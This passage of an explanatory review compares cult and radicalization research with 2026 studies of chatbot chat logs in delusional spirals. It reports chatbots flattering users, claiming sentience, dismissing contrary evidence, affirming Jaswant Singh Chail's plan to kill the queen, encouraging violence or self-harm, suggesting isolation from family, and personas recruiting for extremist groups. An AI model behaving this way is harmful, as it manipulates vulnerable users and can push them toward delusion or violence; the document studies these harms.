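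In the first stage, exposure, a feed shows someone provocative material they may not have looked for. Negative material holds attention, so the recommendation algorithm shows more of it, and repetition makes the claims feel familiar and then plausible. People with a grievance are more likely to keep watching.

Settling among people who agree then reinforces the person's beliefs, because a fringe view there seems to be what everyone thinks. A leaked internal analysis from 2016 found that Facebook's own suggestions led to 64 percent of the times users joined extremist groups. Kunst and colleagues caution that some of these users might have found the groups anyway.

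During group integration, membership becomes part of the person's identity, and they may become ready to act. Violent action, the last stage, usually also needs a trigger, such as an attack on the group, a leader's call or a personal crisis.

Kunst and colleagues offer their framework as a hypothetical guide and allow that people can stall, go back, skip steps or leave. This flexibility addresses part of the objection to Moghaddam's staircase, but it also makes the framework harder to refute, since almost any path is compatible with it. Its predictions about particular traits are easier to test. For example, it predicts that lonely people and people unsure of their identity will bond more strongly with a companion chatbot that always agrees with them.

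### Could a chatbot replace the group?

The framework's most original claim is about group integration. In earlier theories, validation, belonging and certainty come from other people. Kunst and colleagues argue that a companion chatbot, a program designed to act as a friend or partner, could soon provide them too. A group also restrains its members, because they have to compromise and follow rules, and a fellow plotter may get frightened or have moral doubts. A chatbot can give approval without any of this restraint. A person acting alone could have some of the experience of belonging to a cell, with their own grievances taking the place of a recruiter's ideology.

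Two psychological mechanisms are thought to turn this approval into readiness to act. One is identity fusion, a visceral feeling of being one with a group or another person, so that a threat to them feels like a threat to oneself. Kunst and colleagues suggest that people could fuse with a chatbot and become willing to act on its behalf. The other is misplaced certainty, an unyielding conviction along with a sense that other people doubt or oppose it. Someone in this state may come to see aggression as a justified defense of the truth.

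Brooks doesn't fit the second description well, because he had doubts throughout. A person can evidently spend hundreds of hours in a spiral without reaching the certainty that the framework associates with violence.

Kunst and colleagues separate the parts of the framework that have good evidence from those that don't:

| Stage | Well supported | Disputed or speculative |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | People attend to negative material and come to like what is familiar; feeds respond to their attention with more of the same | Whether recommenders create rabbit holes; whether risk factors known from offline studies work the same way online |
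| Reinforcement | Like-minded people cluster online and overestimate how many others agree; language models can write persuasively | How much clustering comes from recommendations and how much from users' choices; whether AI persuasion leads to violence |
| Group integration | Discussion among like-minded people makes views more extreme; misplaced certainty helps people justify violence; chatbots tend to affirm | Whether people can fuse with a chatbot as they do with a group; what would make someone follow its violent suggestions |

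Most of the solid evidence concerns human groups and feeds. Kunst and colleagues consider it well supported that chatbots affirm their users and that this can make political attitudes more extreme. They say the support for the claim that a companion chatbot moves someone toward violence over a long period is mainly anecdotal. Their leading example is Jaswant Singh Chail, the Windsor Castle intruder, whom Torous also cites.

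### Jaswant Singh Chail and "Sarai"

On Christmas morning 2021, a police officer found Chail, then 19, in the castle's private grounds with a loaded crossbow and a metal mask. He said he was there to kill the queen. Kunst and colleagues report that he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a companion he had created on the app Replika, and describe Sarai as a sycophantic cheerleader for his violent fantasies. Fortune (2023) likewise reported that a chatbot "girlfriend" had encouraged him. The judge's sentencing remarks in *R v Chail* (Hilliard, 2023) describe a more complicated sequence.

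Chail told a psychiatrist that he formed the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre of Indians by British troops at Amritsar. That spring he applied to several armed services and to the Ministry of Defence Police, partly to get close to the royal family. In September he searched online for "Sandringham Christmas", and on 9 November he bought the crossbow. He joined Replika on 2 December. If the count of 5,000 messages is right, he and Sarai averaged more than 200 a day over the next three weeks.

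On 5 December he told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. Six days later he wrote that he would probably die achieving his purpose, and Sarai replied that his purpose was to live. On 13 December he asked whether he was mad, delusional or insecure, and the chatbot answered that it did not think so, much as ChatGPT would later reassure Brooks. On 22 December he asked about going after his target earlier than planned. Sarai reassured him that this would be all right, and he booked a train to Windsor the same day. On Christmas Eve he wrote that he would die the next day. The chatbot replied that it would never let that happen, but also agreed that they would be united in death.

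Chail later told the police that he had given himself up because he remembered Sarai's words about living, and the judge accepted this. But Chail gave that explanation two months after his arrest, and in the first two days he was still saying that his purpose was to kill the queen, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. If it is true, the same chatbot encouraged the plan and helped to end it. Its replies seem to have followed whatever Chail wrote, including his wish to die and to be with it forever.

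The three psychiatrists who gave evidence disagreed about Chail's illness. Two who had treated him at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, believed he was psychotic at the time. The prosecution's expert, Nigel Blackwood, thought he was a lonely, frustrated young man who wanted notoriety and knew he was talking to software. But Blackwood also thought the chatbot might have strengthened Chail's intentions, and one of the Broadmoor psychiatrists thought loneliness and depression had made Chail particularly vulnerable to its encouragement.

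Hilliard concluded that Chail became psychotic sometime between September and Christmas, and that he had the delusion that he was communicating with an angel through the app. The judge also found that the idea of killing the queen was not a product of illness, because it came before the psychosis. He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, to begin in hospital, and a further five years on licence, under supervision after release.

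Chail had a cause, a target and a weapon before he created Sarai, so the chatbot did not turn a harmless user into an assassin. He also already had the wish to matter, having failed to get into the forces and written in his journal of a "need for being known". His narrative was in place too, and it combined the massacre with a fantasy of being a Sith, a villain from *Star Wars*. He had no network that approved of the plan, unless one counts the imaginary figures he had talked to since childhood. Either a network, Kruglanski's third ingredient, isn't always necessary, or imaginary companions can serve as one.

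Sarai may still have affected what Chail did with the plan. He told one psychiatrist that being united with it in the afterlife was quite a big motivation, which at least suggests identity fusion. But he does not look like an example of misplaced certainty, because in his journal he called himself delusional and mocked the idea that he would be the one to kill the queen.

Chail also wrote in his journal that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai, which is perhaps the most important detail. If he had told a friend on 5 December that he was an assassin, the friend would have had almost three weeks to tell someone. This fits the argument about missing restraint better than the view that the chatbot cheered him on. It is unknown whether he would have gone to Windsor without the app. The court had to decide how responsible Chail was, and it could do so without isolating the chatbot's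 effect. His psychosis also makes the case a poor guide to users who are well.

### Later cases

According to Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, Chail's was still the only confirmed case at the end of 2025 in which a chatbot helped someone radicalize themselves toward political violence, though a case in the French courts might become another. Allen distinguishes this from the use of AI to plan attacks, which happened several times in 2025, including before the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs and a stabbing at a Finnish school.

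The cases that became public in 2026 also mostly concern planning. In November, an Australian court sentenced a Sydney teenager for preparing a terrorist attack in 2024, when he had just turned 14. He said he first saw extremist content on TikTok and used AI for his plans, according to Hindustan Times' *Teen who admitted planning terror attack in Sydney says he used AI* (2026). The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI* reports that police in Montreal allege a teenager suspected of plotting a school attack may also have used AI to plan it. That allegation has not been tested in court. In both cases, AI was reportedly used for planning, and it remains unclear whether a chatbot had any part in making the teenager want to carry out an attack.

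Someone could also build a chatbot to recruit people. Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism law for the British government, used the Character.ai app to talk to a character whose creator had described it as a senior Islamic State commander. The character tried to recruit him. Allen had a similar experience with a character based on a fascist philosopher, which recommended an Australian neo-Nazi group as a place to start. Neither man found evidence that real extremists had made these characters. A user would also have to find such a character and keep talking to it, whereas Billal's recruiters contacted him and paid for his visa.

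## How do cults recruit and keep members?

Cult recruiters are easier to observe than online recruiters like Billal's, who usually work in private. Since the 1960s, sociologists have watched from inside religious groups as members tried to convert newcomers, and many former members have described their own experience of the process.

In everyday use, a cult is a group that demands extreme devotion to a leader or a doctrine. Many sociologists prefer the term "new religious movement". Kent and Lindquist observe in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology* that scholars who use that term tend to view the groups favorably, while those who say "cult" tend to be critical. Much of the evidence comes from one group, the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in Korea and whose members outsiders called "Moonies". This evidence may not describe other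 groups well.

### Seven conditions for conversion

The best-known model of conversion is based on the church's first American followers. *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) gave the group a false name, but *The Lofland Stark Conversion Model* (Snow and Phillips) identifies it. Its members expected God to restore the earth to the condition of the Garden of Eden by 1967. Lofland and Stark drew on observation inside the group from early 1962 to mid-1963 and had full information on 15 of the 21 people who had converted by then. They concluded that conversion required seven conditions, each of which reduces the number of people available to recruit.

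Three of the conditions apply before a person meets the group. First, the person has long felt a painful gap between their life and what they hoped for. Elmer, for example, was a factory worker who had failed at two colleges but thought of himself as a young Thomas Edison and was gathering parts for a tiny helicopter to herd cattle. Lofland and Stark thought the converts' troubles were no worse than those of many people who never join anything, but that the converts felt them more acutely and for longer than most people do. Second, the person understands such problems in religious terms rather than psychiatric or political ones. Third, ordinary churches have disappointed them, so they have come to see themselves as seekers.

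The other four conditions concern timing and other people. The person meets the group at a turning point, such as a move, a business failure or the end of a degree. They become attached to a member, often while they still doubt the doctrine. As Lofland and Stark put it, "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends." People outside the group who might object are absent, far away or unaware. The first six conditions were enough to make someone profess the belief. Converts who devoted their lives to it also met the seventh, daily contact with committed members.

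Two cases show how closely people's beliefs followed the company they kept. A newly married student was drawing close to the group, but his wife could not accept it. One night he arrived in tears and said he was leaving, though he still thought the message was probably true. He stopped believing it only months later. In the other case, members spent 11 months pressing a lukewarm German woman to give up her apartment and live with them. Within two months of moving in, she was completely dedicated, and she later returned to Germany as a missionary.

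The members evidently understood this. They posed as fellow seekers at religious gatherings and gave top priority to getting interested people into their communal houses. Lofland and Stark did not think the doctrine had any special hold on the people who accepted it. The group's main advantage over its rivals was that its members happened to be there and were ready to make friends.

All 15 cases fit the model, but Lofland and Stark had derived it from those cases, and most people could find some tension or turning point in their past if asked. In *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion*, Greil and Rudy (1984) compared the model with ten case studies of different groups. They rejected several of the conditions on conceptual grounds and found others only in certain kinds of group. Only emotional bonds and intensive interaction with members seemed indispensable. Edward Breschel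 reports in an encyclopedia entry on Lofland that Lofland later denied having meant the model for wider use, although he and Stark had recommended it in their 1965 article as a starting point for studying other groups.

Like Kruglanski's network, both surviving conditions require other people, or a chatbot that can take their place.

### What recruiters and leaders do

Lofland and Stark's model is mostly about the convert. Two other well-known schemes describe what a group does to its members. The psychiatrist Robert Lifton studied "thought reform", the Chinese Communist programs of the 1950s that tried to replace people's political beliefs. He identified eight features of the environment where it took place. Margaret Singer, a psychologist who interviewed nearly 300 current and former cult members in the 1970s, applied his scheme to cults. The examples in this table are hers.

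| Lifton's criterion | Meaning | Example from a cult |
|---|---|---|
| Milieu control | The group controls what members hear and say | A ban on "gossip" keeps members from sharing doubts |
| Loading the language | Jargon replaces ordinary words and discourages critical thought | Members call dishonest fund-raising "heavenly deception" |
| Demand for purity | Every idea and act is wholly good or wholly bad | Members feel constant guilt for falling short |
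| Confession | Members reveal past faults, which the group can later use against them | Recruits stand up and describe something bad they have done |
| Mystical manipulation | Feelings that the group has engineered seem spontaneous | Leaders insist that nobody influenced members to come |
| Doctrine over person | The doctrine overrides a member's own memory and experience | A man who once took three puffs of marijuana calls himself a former addict |
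| Sacred science | The doctrine has the authority of science and applies to everyone | A leader claims to continue the work of Freud or the Buddha |
| Dispensing of existence | Only members are fully worthy people | Members regard outsiders as lower beings |

Singer also proposed six conditions under which thought reform can work on people who are free to leave. The group hides its plan to change the recruit. It controls the recruit's time and, if possible, surroundings, and creates a sense of powerlessness and dependence. It discourages old habits and attitudes, and rewards new ones. It also presents a closed system of logic in which any criticism shows a fault in the critic. When one woman objected that the money she was collecting in the name of a children's home really went to the leader's headquarters, her team leader said the objection was evidence of her "degraded mentality".

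Singer considers the hidden plan central because a recruit who doesn't know about it cannot give informed consent. Recruiters rely on a few tactics that appear in many accounts.

Love-bombing is intense affection and praise for a newcomer. A recruiter might sit next to a guest at every meal, admire whatever he says and tell him he already feels like one of the family. Controlling information means keeping the newcomer from facts and people that might change his mind. The recruiter might fill a weekend with lectures and group activities, then advise the guest not to discuss the teachings with his parents until he understands them better.

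Loaded language consists of terms with a judgment built into them. A former member told Singer that leaders used to scold her for being "too horizontal", meaning she had listened sympathetically to another member. When a recruiter teaches a newcomer this term, the newcomer also learns to see sympathy between members as a fault.

In stepwise commitment, a recruiter asks for something small, then for a little more. Singer describes a young man who accepted an invitation to a lecture. He took off his shoes because everyone else had, lowered his voice to match theirs and kept his questions to himself. He declined an invitation to a second lecture, but if he had returned, the group could next have asked him to say something in front of everyone. Singer considered public statements especially effective because people tend to act in line with what they have said aloud and then conclude that they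 believe it.

### How often does recruitment work?

Most people who meet a recruiter say no. *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011) looks back on the best-known study of how people respond to recruiters. Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, began the study after the Unification Church offered her access. She insisted on independent funding and a complete list of British members, so she could choose interviewees at random. She also lived in the church's centers for days or weeks at a time.

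Barker followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. About 90 percent had no further involvement, 8 percent joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4 percent were still members two years later. Around the same time, the psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed 104 potential converts in the United States, and Barker calls his results remarkably similar. She counted fewer than 150 Moonies in Britain at a time when many Britons believed there were tens of thousands.

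Barker concluded that the church's techniques were neither irresistible nor irreversible. The sociologist James Richardson found the same pattern in The Family, formerly the Children of God. More than 57,000 people joined it over about 25 years, but it had only about 3,000 adult members at the end. He argued that if these groups had a powerful technique for controlling minds, they should have been much larger.

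The psychologist Michael Langone and others who believe that cults manipulate their members find the same 4 percent strikingly high for so brief a contact. At the evangelist Billy Graham's mass meetings, they note, about 1 percent of the audience came forward to commit to Christ. Those people then went home to their families and jobs, while the Unification Church's recruits became full-time missionaries. The critics add that nobody responsible ever claimed manipulation works on everyone, and they argue that a technique can be manipulative even if most people resist it.

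Graham's audiences, however, are a loose comparison, because people who agree to a residential workshop are probably already more interested than people who go to hear a famous preacher for an evening. The net analogy has a different weakness. If manipulation is defined by a group's methods and not by their results, even a very low recruitment rate could not be evidence against manipulation.

The figures rule out a technique that works on nearly everybody, but they can't show how much the few who stayed were influenced by the workshop and how much they were already inclined to join. Nobody knows how many equally interested people would have joined without attending one.

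### The brainwashing controversy

In 1951, the journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing," translated from a Chinese expression, to describe Communist indoctrination. By the mid-1970s, anxious parents were hearing that new religions did the same to young adults without prisons or violence. Some parents hired "deprogrammers" to abduct their children, and courts ordered several groups to pay millions of dollars to people who said the groups had brainwashed them.

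Richardson and the psychologist Dick Anthony objected that the original research did not support this use of the idea. The Communist programs had generally changed people's outward behavior, often only briefly, so they were a poor model for sincere conversion without physical force. The samples were also small. Lifton had studied 40 people, and Edgar Schein, another pioneer of the field, had based his early work on 15 American civilians who had been imprisoned in China.

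Richardson also argued that brainwashing theory treated converts as passive, when many had gone looking for a new religion. Studies had found benefits from membership, such as less distress and less drug use. He pointed out that the theory was convenient because it let parents blame the group for an adult child's choice and let former members disown a decision they regretted. Deprogrammers taught the theory to the people they deprogrammed, so those people's later testimony was not independent evidence for it.

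Langone replied that sociologists were attacking a crude popular version of brainwashing in which the victim becomes a robot, whereas clinicians had described a less absolute process in which group pressure interacts with a person's character and circumstances. One psychiatrist who studied more than 60 people at various stages of involvement judged that about 60 percent had been seriously unhappy or disturbed for years. He considered the other 40 percent essentially normal and attributed their conversions to aggressive recruiting or to a painful but ordinary crisis of growing up. From 1997 the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki also defended brainwashing as a legitimate scientific concept.

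Much of the disagreement is about what "brainwashing" means. Kent and Lindquist find that the debaters never settled whether it is a psychological condition or a social program. Barker used the word for a condition in which people can no longer decide for themselves whether to join. Nine in ten of the guests she counted decided not to join, which is strong evidence against brainwashing in that sense. Her figures are much weaker evidence on whether some groups run programs that put members under heavy psychological pressure. Stephen Kent is not neutral, because he has defended the concept as useful in published exchanges with another sociologist, Lorne Dawson. But the ambiguity he and Lindquist describe does appear in both sides' arguments.

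Both sides also had interests to protect. Scholars testified as paid experts in lawsuits, and some accepted support from the groups they studied. Barker acknowledged in 1995 that social scientists had sometimes withheld unflattering information about new religions because they feared others would use it to justify abuses such as deprogramming.

A different problem for the critics of cults was that they mostly met people from one church. In a survey of 426 former members published in 1986, 44 percent came from the Unification Church and 70 percent had been deprogrammed. Langone's survey, published in 1992, covered about 300 people from 101 groups. Only 13 percent had been deprogrammed, and 60 percent had left without outside intervention. Langone thinks the Unification Church's unusually systematic training camp at Booneville, California, had shaped the whole picture of how cults recruit.

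### Exit costs

Zablocki made the argument more productive by asking why people stay. In a 1998 paper, he proposed studying brainwashing through exit costs, meaning what a person would lose by leaving. He quoted Kent's view that brainwashing is useful for keeping members, not for obtaining them. The distinction matters because a deceptive recruiter may bring someone into a fairly harmless group, a person may freely join a group that later becomes very hard to leave, and people who grow up in a group are never recruited.

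Many of the practices that Lifton and Singer list make more sense as ways to make leaving harder than as ways to win converts. Suppose a member has handed over her savings, quit her job and broken with her parents, and now finds it tiring to talk to anyone who doesn't share the group's jargon. If she leaves, she loses her home, income and friends at once, so she can have serious doubts and still stay. One young woman said she put every doubt about her group on an invisible shelf to avoid dealing with it. She left when the shelf became too heavy and collapsed.

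Exit costs could also help to explain the high turnover among newcomers, who have not yet given up much. Most of the people who joined after Barker's workshops left voluntarily within two years. By contrast, the former members in Langone's survey had stayed for an average of 6.7 years, although his sample was not representative. High exit costs don't always prevent people from leaving. Barker later found that a large majority of the first generation born into the Unification Church had left, even though leaving could put them at odds with their parents.

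The idea applies to beliefs as well as groups. Brooks had no group to leave, but giving up his theory meant losing his mission to protect the banks.

### "When Prophecy Fails"

People who have sacrificed a lot for a belief may also have a motive to keep it when events contradict it. The most famous evidence comes from a small flying-saucer group near Chicago. Its leader, Dorothy Martin, announced that a great flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that aliens would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe.

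*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that the group had made little effort to recruit before the predicted date. When neither the flood nor the aliens came, Martin received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the disaster. The members then became more convinced and rushed to tell the newspapers. The book attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with the facts or with each other. A believer who has sacrificed a great deal and has the support of other believers can ease this discomfort by winning converts, because each convert makes the belief seem more plausible.

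The psychologists' own notes contradict much of this. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Thomas Kelly (2025) drew on UFO magazines of the period and a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers, and found that the group had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's closest followers, had sent two announcements of the flood to editors, and a UFO magazine printed both. Shortly before the date, Festinger and Schachter watched Laughead and another member try to persuade five visiting teenagers, and described it as "real proselytizing".

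The researchers also influenced the group they were observing. One of the paid observers invented a dream about a luminous man saving her from a flood, and Martin took it as independent confirmation. Members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night the aliens failed to appear, he dismissed Martin's first attempt at an explanation, walked out of the house and told Laughead that he was losing faith. Laughead answered that he had given up nearly everything for the cause and said, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back inside and said his doubts were gone. Martin then brightened and wrote the message that the flood was off.

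Laughead's answer states very clearly how much he stood to lose by leaving, but he was trying to comfort a man who was only pretending to doubt. The scene is better evidence of what reassurance from a trusted person can do than of how believers behave when left alone.

The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a magazine that she hadn't really expected the aliens to pick her up physically. She went on channeling messages for decades under another name, but Kelly found no defense of the failed prophecy in the 24 volumes of her teachings that later followers compiled.

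Kelly's evidence that recruiting did not begin with the failed prophecy is very strong, because so much of it comes from the researchers themselves. His claim that the belief died is less well supported. Members held on to the revised message for at least a few days, and the threat of police action and psychiatric commitment helped scatter them. Laughead later suggested that perhaps it was their spirits that had been lifted, which sounds more like reinterpreting the prophecy than giving it up. The historian Aaron Gulyas said in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* that Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFO belief deepened despite the failure. Kelly does not count this as persistence, because such beliefs were common in their circle and did not depend on Martin's prediction.

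Kelly reviews several other groups that offer a better test. A 1962 study of Pentecostals who had expected a catastrophe did not find the predicted burst of recruiting. A Baha'i sect lost members, conviction and enthusiasm after a similar prophecy failed, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed prophecies reduced recruiting.

Scholars of religion have nevertheless tended to believe that groups usually survive a failed prophecy. J. Gordon Melton, for example, argued that religious groups rest on a structure of beliefs and not on one date. In a second paper, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly attributes this belief partly to survivorship bias, because groups that collapse are harder to find and study than groups that last. In the published cases, the most common outcome was that the group ceased to exist. Groups did better if their prophecy came from a widely accepted authority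 such as the Bible than if it came from a leader's personal revelations.

None of this refutes the general theory of cognitive dissonance, which also rests on many experiments. Eddie Harmon-Jones, a psychologist who studies dissonance, has replied to critics in *cognitive dissonance and journalism*. The theory never implied that a failed prediction always strengthens belief or that any strengthening lasts, and the 1956 book set five conditions for belief to strengthen.

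The evidence therefore supports only a much weaker version of the popular claim that failed predictions make believers more fervent. Some people who have sacrificed a lot for a prediction explain away its failure for a time, especially if someone they trust tells them they were right, but more often the group shrinks or falls apart.

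## Which of these dynamics appear in real chat logs?

On the night Dorothy Martin's prophecy failed, a few reassuring words from Riecken revived her. A chatbot can reassure its user hundreds of times a day, and the chat history preserves every reply. In 2026 researchers published the first detailed studies of such histories, so we can now check how much of what Lofland, Singer and others described also happens between a person and a chatbot.

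### Nineteen chat histories

The most detailed study is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026). It covers 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or whose relatives said so. Their logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067.

Some of the 19 participants answered an online survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and others came through the Human Line Project. Moore and colleagues excluded non-English logs, files they could not process, and logs that showed no sign of delusions. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model that OpenAI replaced with GPT-5 in August 2025, so the results concern software now several generations old.

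Nine of the users developed pseudoscientific theories, nine discussed whether the chatbot was conscious, and some did both. One began by writing a screenplay with the chatbot, had it play a recurring character and fell in love with that character. Another asked for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with one of the chatbot's personas. A third came to believe that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide against it, and died by suicide while still exchanging messages with the chatbot.

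The team counted what was in the messages using codes, which are labels with a definition and examples. Five researchers read samples from every log they had and three logs in full, and listed the themes they noticed. A psychiatrist on the team helped refine the list, which also drew on standard questionnaires for psychosis. The researchers then labeled messages by hand, compared their labels with a language model's, and rewrote the definitions that had caused disagreement. After three rounds, they had reduced the original 53 codes to 28.

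Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it fit each code, using the three previous messages as context. A score of 7 counted as a match for most codes, but the more serious ones required a 9. The model applied some codes too often, so the percentages are approximate. Most are averages of the 19 users' individual rates, which keeps one user who accounts for 31 percent of all the messages from dominating the results.

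### What the chatbots wrote

More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages matched at least one code for sycophancy. Praise or encouragement appeared in 65 percent. In 37.5 percent, the chatbot attributed historic, cosmic or spiritual importance to the user or to the ideas in the chat. Moore and colleagues often saw these combined in a single reply, which rephrased the user's idea, extended it, and then called it unique and hugely consequential. Brooks got a similar reply to his remark about two-dimensional mathematics.

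Less often, in 7.7 percent of its messages, the chatbot told users that it understood or supported them as nobody else did, but 17 of the 19 users received at least five such messages. It explained away contrary evidence in 2.7 percent of its messages. That figure is low partly because the code applies only when a message discusses such evidence, and many conversations never did. When one user brought articles and friends' accounts that contradicted the idea of a sentient AI, the chatbot dismissed this evidence. It also persuaded the user that they were in danger for having found something that others had tried to suppress.

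The chatbots claimed or implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21 percent of their messages. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point and expressed a friendly bond with it, and 15 expressed romantic interest. After a romantic message from the user, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

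Moore and colleagues also tested whether certain kinds of message tended to come before a long continuation of the conversation. For each code, they fitted this equation to the messages:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (fraction of conversation completed) + error

The coefficient β₁, once exponentiated, shows how much longer the rest of the conversation was after a message with the code than after one without it at the same relative position. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Claims of sentience and of grand significance also preceded longer conversations. This does not establish that affection keeps people talking, because someone in love with a chatbot may talk to it for longer whatever it replies, and a topic that arises mainly in long conversations would produce the same correlation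 even if it had no effect on their length.

The researchers read every message that the program had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. After suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 percent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent. After violent messages, it discouraged violence in only 16.7 percent of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3 percent (one passage in an earlier preprint gives 17 percent). But only three users wrote five or more of the suicidal messages, and only two wrote five or more of the violent ones. The percentages therefore depend on very few people and are weak evidence of how chatbots respond to such messages in general.

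The study also has no ordinary conversations for comparison. Chatbots praise people who are only asking for help with a cover letter, so some of that 65 percent would probably appear in any chat history. Moore and colleagues accept this and say their codes are meant to characterize these 19 cases, not to distinguish delusional conversations from normal ones. It seems less likely that a third of the messages in an ordinary chat would call the user's ideas historic or cosmic, but nobody has applied the same codes to ordinary chats.

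### What the users remember

Logs don't show what people hoped to gain from the conversation. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine members of an online community for people who had been through such a spiral. Many participants in the chat-log study also gave interviews to this team, so the two studies are not fully independent.

The interviewees often began by using the chatbot for practical tasks, such as work or writing. They then moved toward emotional support, role-play or intense collaboration on a large theory, and several came to believe the chatbot was alive. Some published the results, contacted outsiders or pursued patents. They lost sleep and money, and their relationships suffered.

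Several quotations that Yang and colleagues published would fit easily into Kruglanski's theory of the significance quest. One person described the chatbot as offering a "shortcut to being remembered". Another felt that the Tao was speaking directly to them and had given them a job. Interviewees also recalled rejecting concerns from people around them, including their families.

These accounts are memories from people who belong to a community that discusses what went wrong. Richardson's objection to the testimony of deprogrammed cult members partly applies here, since people who have compared their stories may have learned to tell them in similar ways. The chat logs reduce this concern, because Moore and colleagues report that the interviews agreed with what the same people had written at the time.

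### One week of conversations with Claude

Both of those studies started from people who had been harmed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, instead used 1.5 million Claude conversations from a single week in December 2025.

One Claude model screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest for several risks, including "reality distortion potential", a conversation's potential to give the user false beliefs. It rated 0.076 percent of conversations, or roughly 1,100, as severe, meaning that the chatbot had confirmed a delusion or invented information. In 0.048 percent, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief.

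The researchers then used a program to sort descriptions of 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe for reality distortion into 132 groups. In most groups, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. The chatbot usually validated something the user already believed, and rarely fabricated anything outright. Users asked for confirmation, received it and built on it, but seldom tested the belief. In one group of conversations, users described technical glitches and odd coincidences, and the chatbot called these proof of organized stalking, using phrases such as "SMOKING GUN". In another, the chatbot affirmed users' belief that they were prophets or divine beings.

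This closely resembles what happened to the 19 users, so the pattern is not peculiar to ChatGPT or just a product of recruiting people through a support organization. In the Claude study's separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. The pattern may persist because people apparently enjoy this kind of attention while they are getting it, as guests at a recruiter's dinner do.

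However, Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation separately, so a belief that grew over several weeks and dozens of chats could look mild in any one of them. The rate per conversation also does not show how many people were affected. They used a Claude model to do the rating, although its scores were usually close to those of human raters on a test set.

### Matching the older dynamics to the chats

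The table compares seven dynamics from the research on cults and radicalization with the closest evidence from chats and interviews. "Observed" means the behavior appears in the logs, whatever its cause or purpose.

| Older dynamic | Nearest evidence | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love-bombing | Praise or encouragement in 65% of chatbot messages | Moore and colleagues | Observed |
| Special mission | Grand significance in 37.5% of chatbot messages; two of 19 users felt they had to report discoveries to authorities | Moore and colleagues | Observed |
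| Private vocabulary | Mystical or "awakening" themes in 42% of chatbot messages; rituals in six of 19 logs | Moore and colleagues | Partly observed |
| Stepwise commitment | Distortion grows in most kinds of conversation flagged for reality distortion | Sharma and colleagues | Partly observed |
| Isolation | Claims of unique understanding in 7.7% of chatbot messages; users express loneliness in 1.6% of theirs | Moore and colleagues | Partly observed |
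| Rejection of outsiders | Interviewees recall rejecting their families' concerns | Yang and colleagues | Partly observed |
| Exit cost | Some users show distress about message limits or losing a conversation | Sharma and colleagues | Not measured |

Private vocabulary is only partly observed because the code counts mystical themes, many of which are common online. Nobody has counted invented terms like "chronoarithmics". Some users clearly did develop a private language. One invented a ritual greeting, "the wave is fleeting", as a password to check that the same chatbot was still there. Augustin and colleagues review evidence that users and chatbots influence each other's language. In one analysis of 1,319 conversations, GPT-4o adapted strongly to the user's first message, while users gradually took on features of the chatbot's language. But no chat-log study has tested whether private vocabulary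 discourages critical thought, as Lifton and Singer believed jargon does.

Commitment also escalates differently in the chats than in cult recruitment. Singer's recruiter plans each request, whereas in the chats the user often proposes the next step and the chatbot agrees. Beliefs that grow more distorted are compatible with stepwise commitment, but Sharma and colleagues found that when users handed decisions and actions over to Claude, the risk mostly stayed level during the conversation. A proper test would have to check whether small early actions, such as telling a friend about a discovery, make larger ones more likely later.

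Augustin and colleagues cite reported cases in which chatbots advised people to see less of their family and friends. They also describe a man whose mother got angry when he turned off a printer they shared. His chatbot reportedly suggested that her reaction fitted "someone protecting a surveillance asset". None of the 28 codes covers advice to avoid other people, so nobody knows how common such advice is. In the Claude conversations, by contrast, some heavily dependent users avoided other sources of support even though the chatbot had recommended seeking them. A recruiter trying to isolate a newcomer would be unlikely to recommend outside support. Some isolation may also occur simply because someone who spends as much of the day with a chatbot as Brooks did has little time left for anyone else.

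The biggest gap in the evidence is on exit costs, meaning what a person would lose by abandoning the belief. One person told Yang and colleagues that they would not stop using chatbots because they were too productive with them, which shows that a person can keep using chatbots after giving up the belief. To measure exit costs, researchers would have to ask people during a spiral what they would lose, and then check whether those with more to lose keep the belief longer.

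### Where the comparison fails

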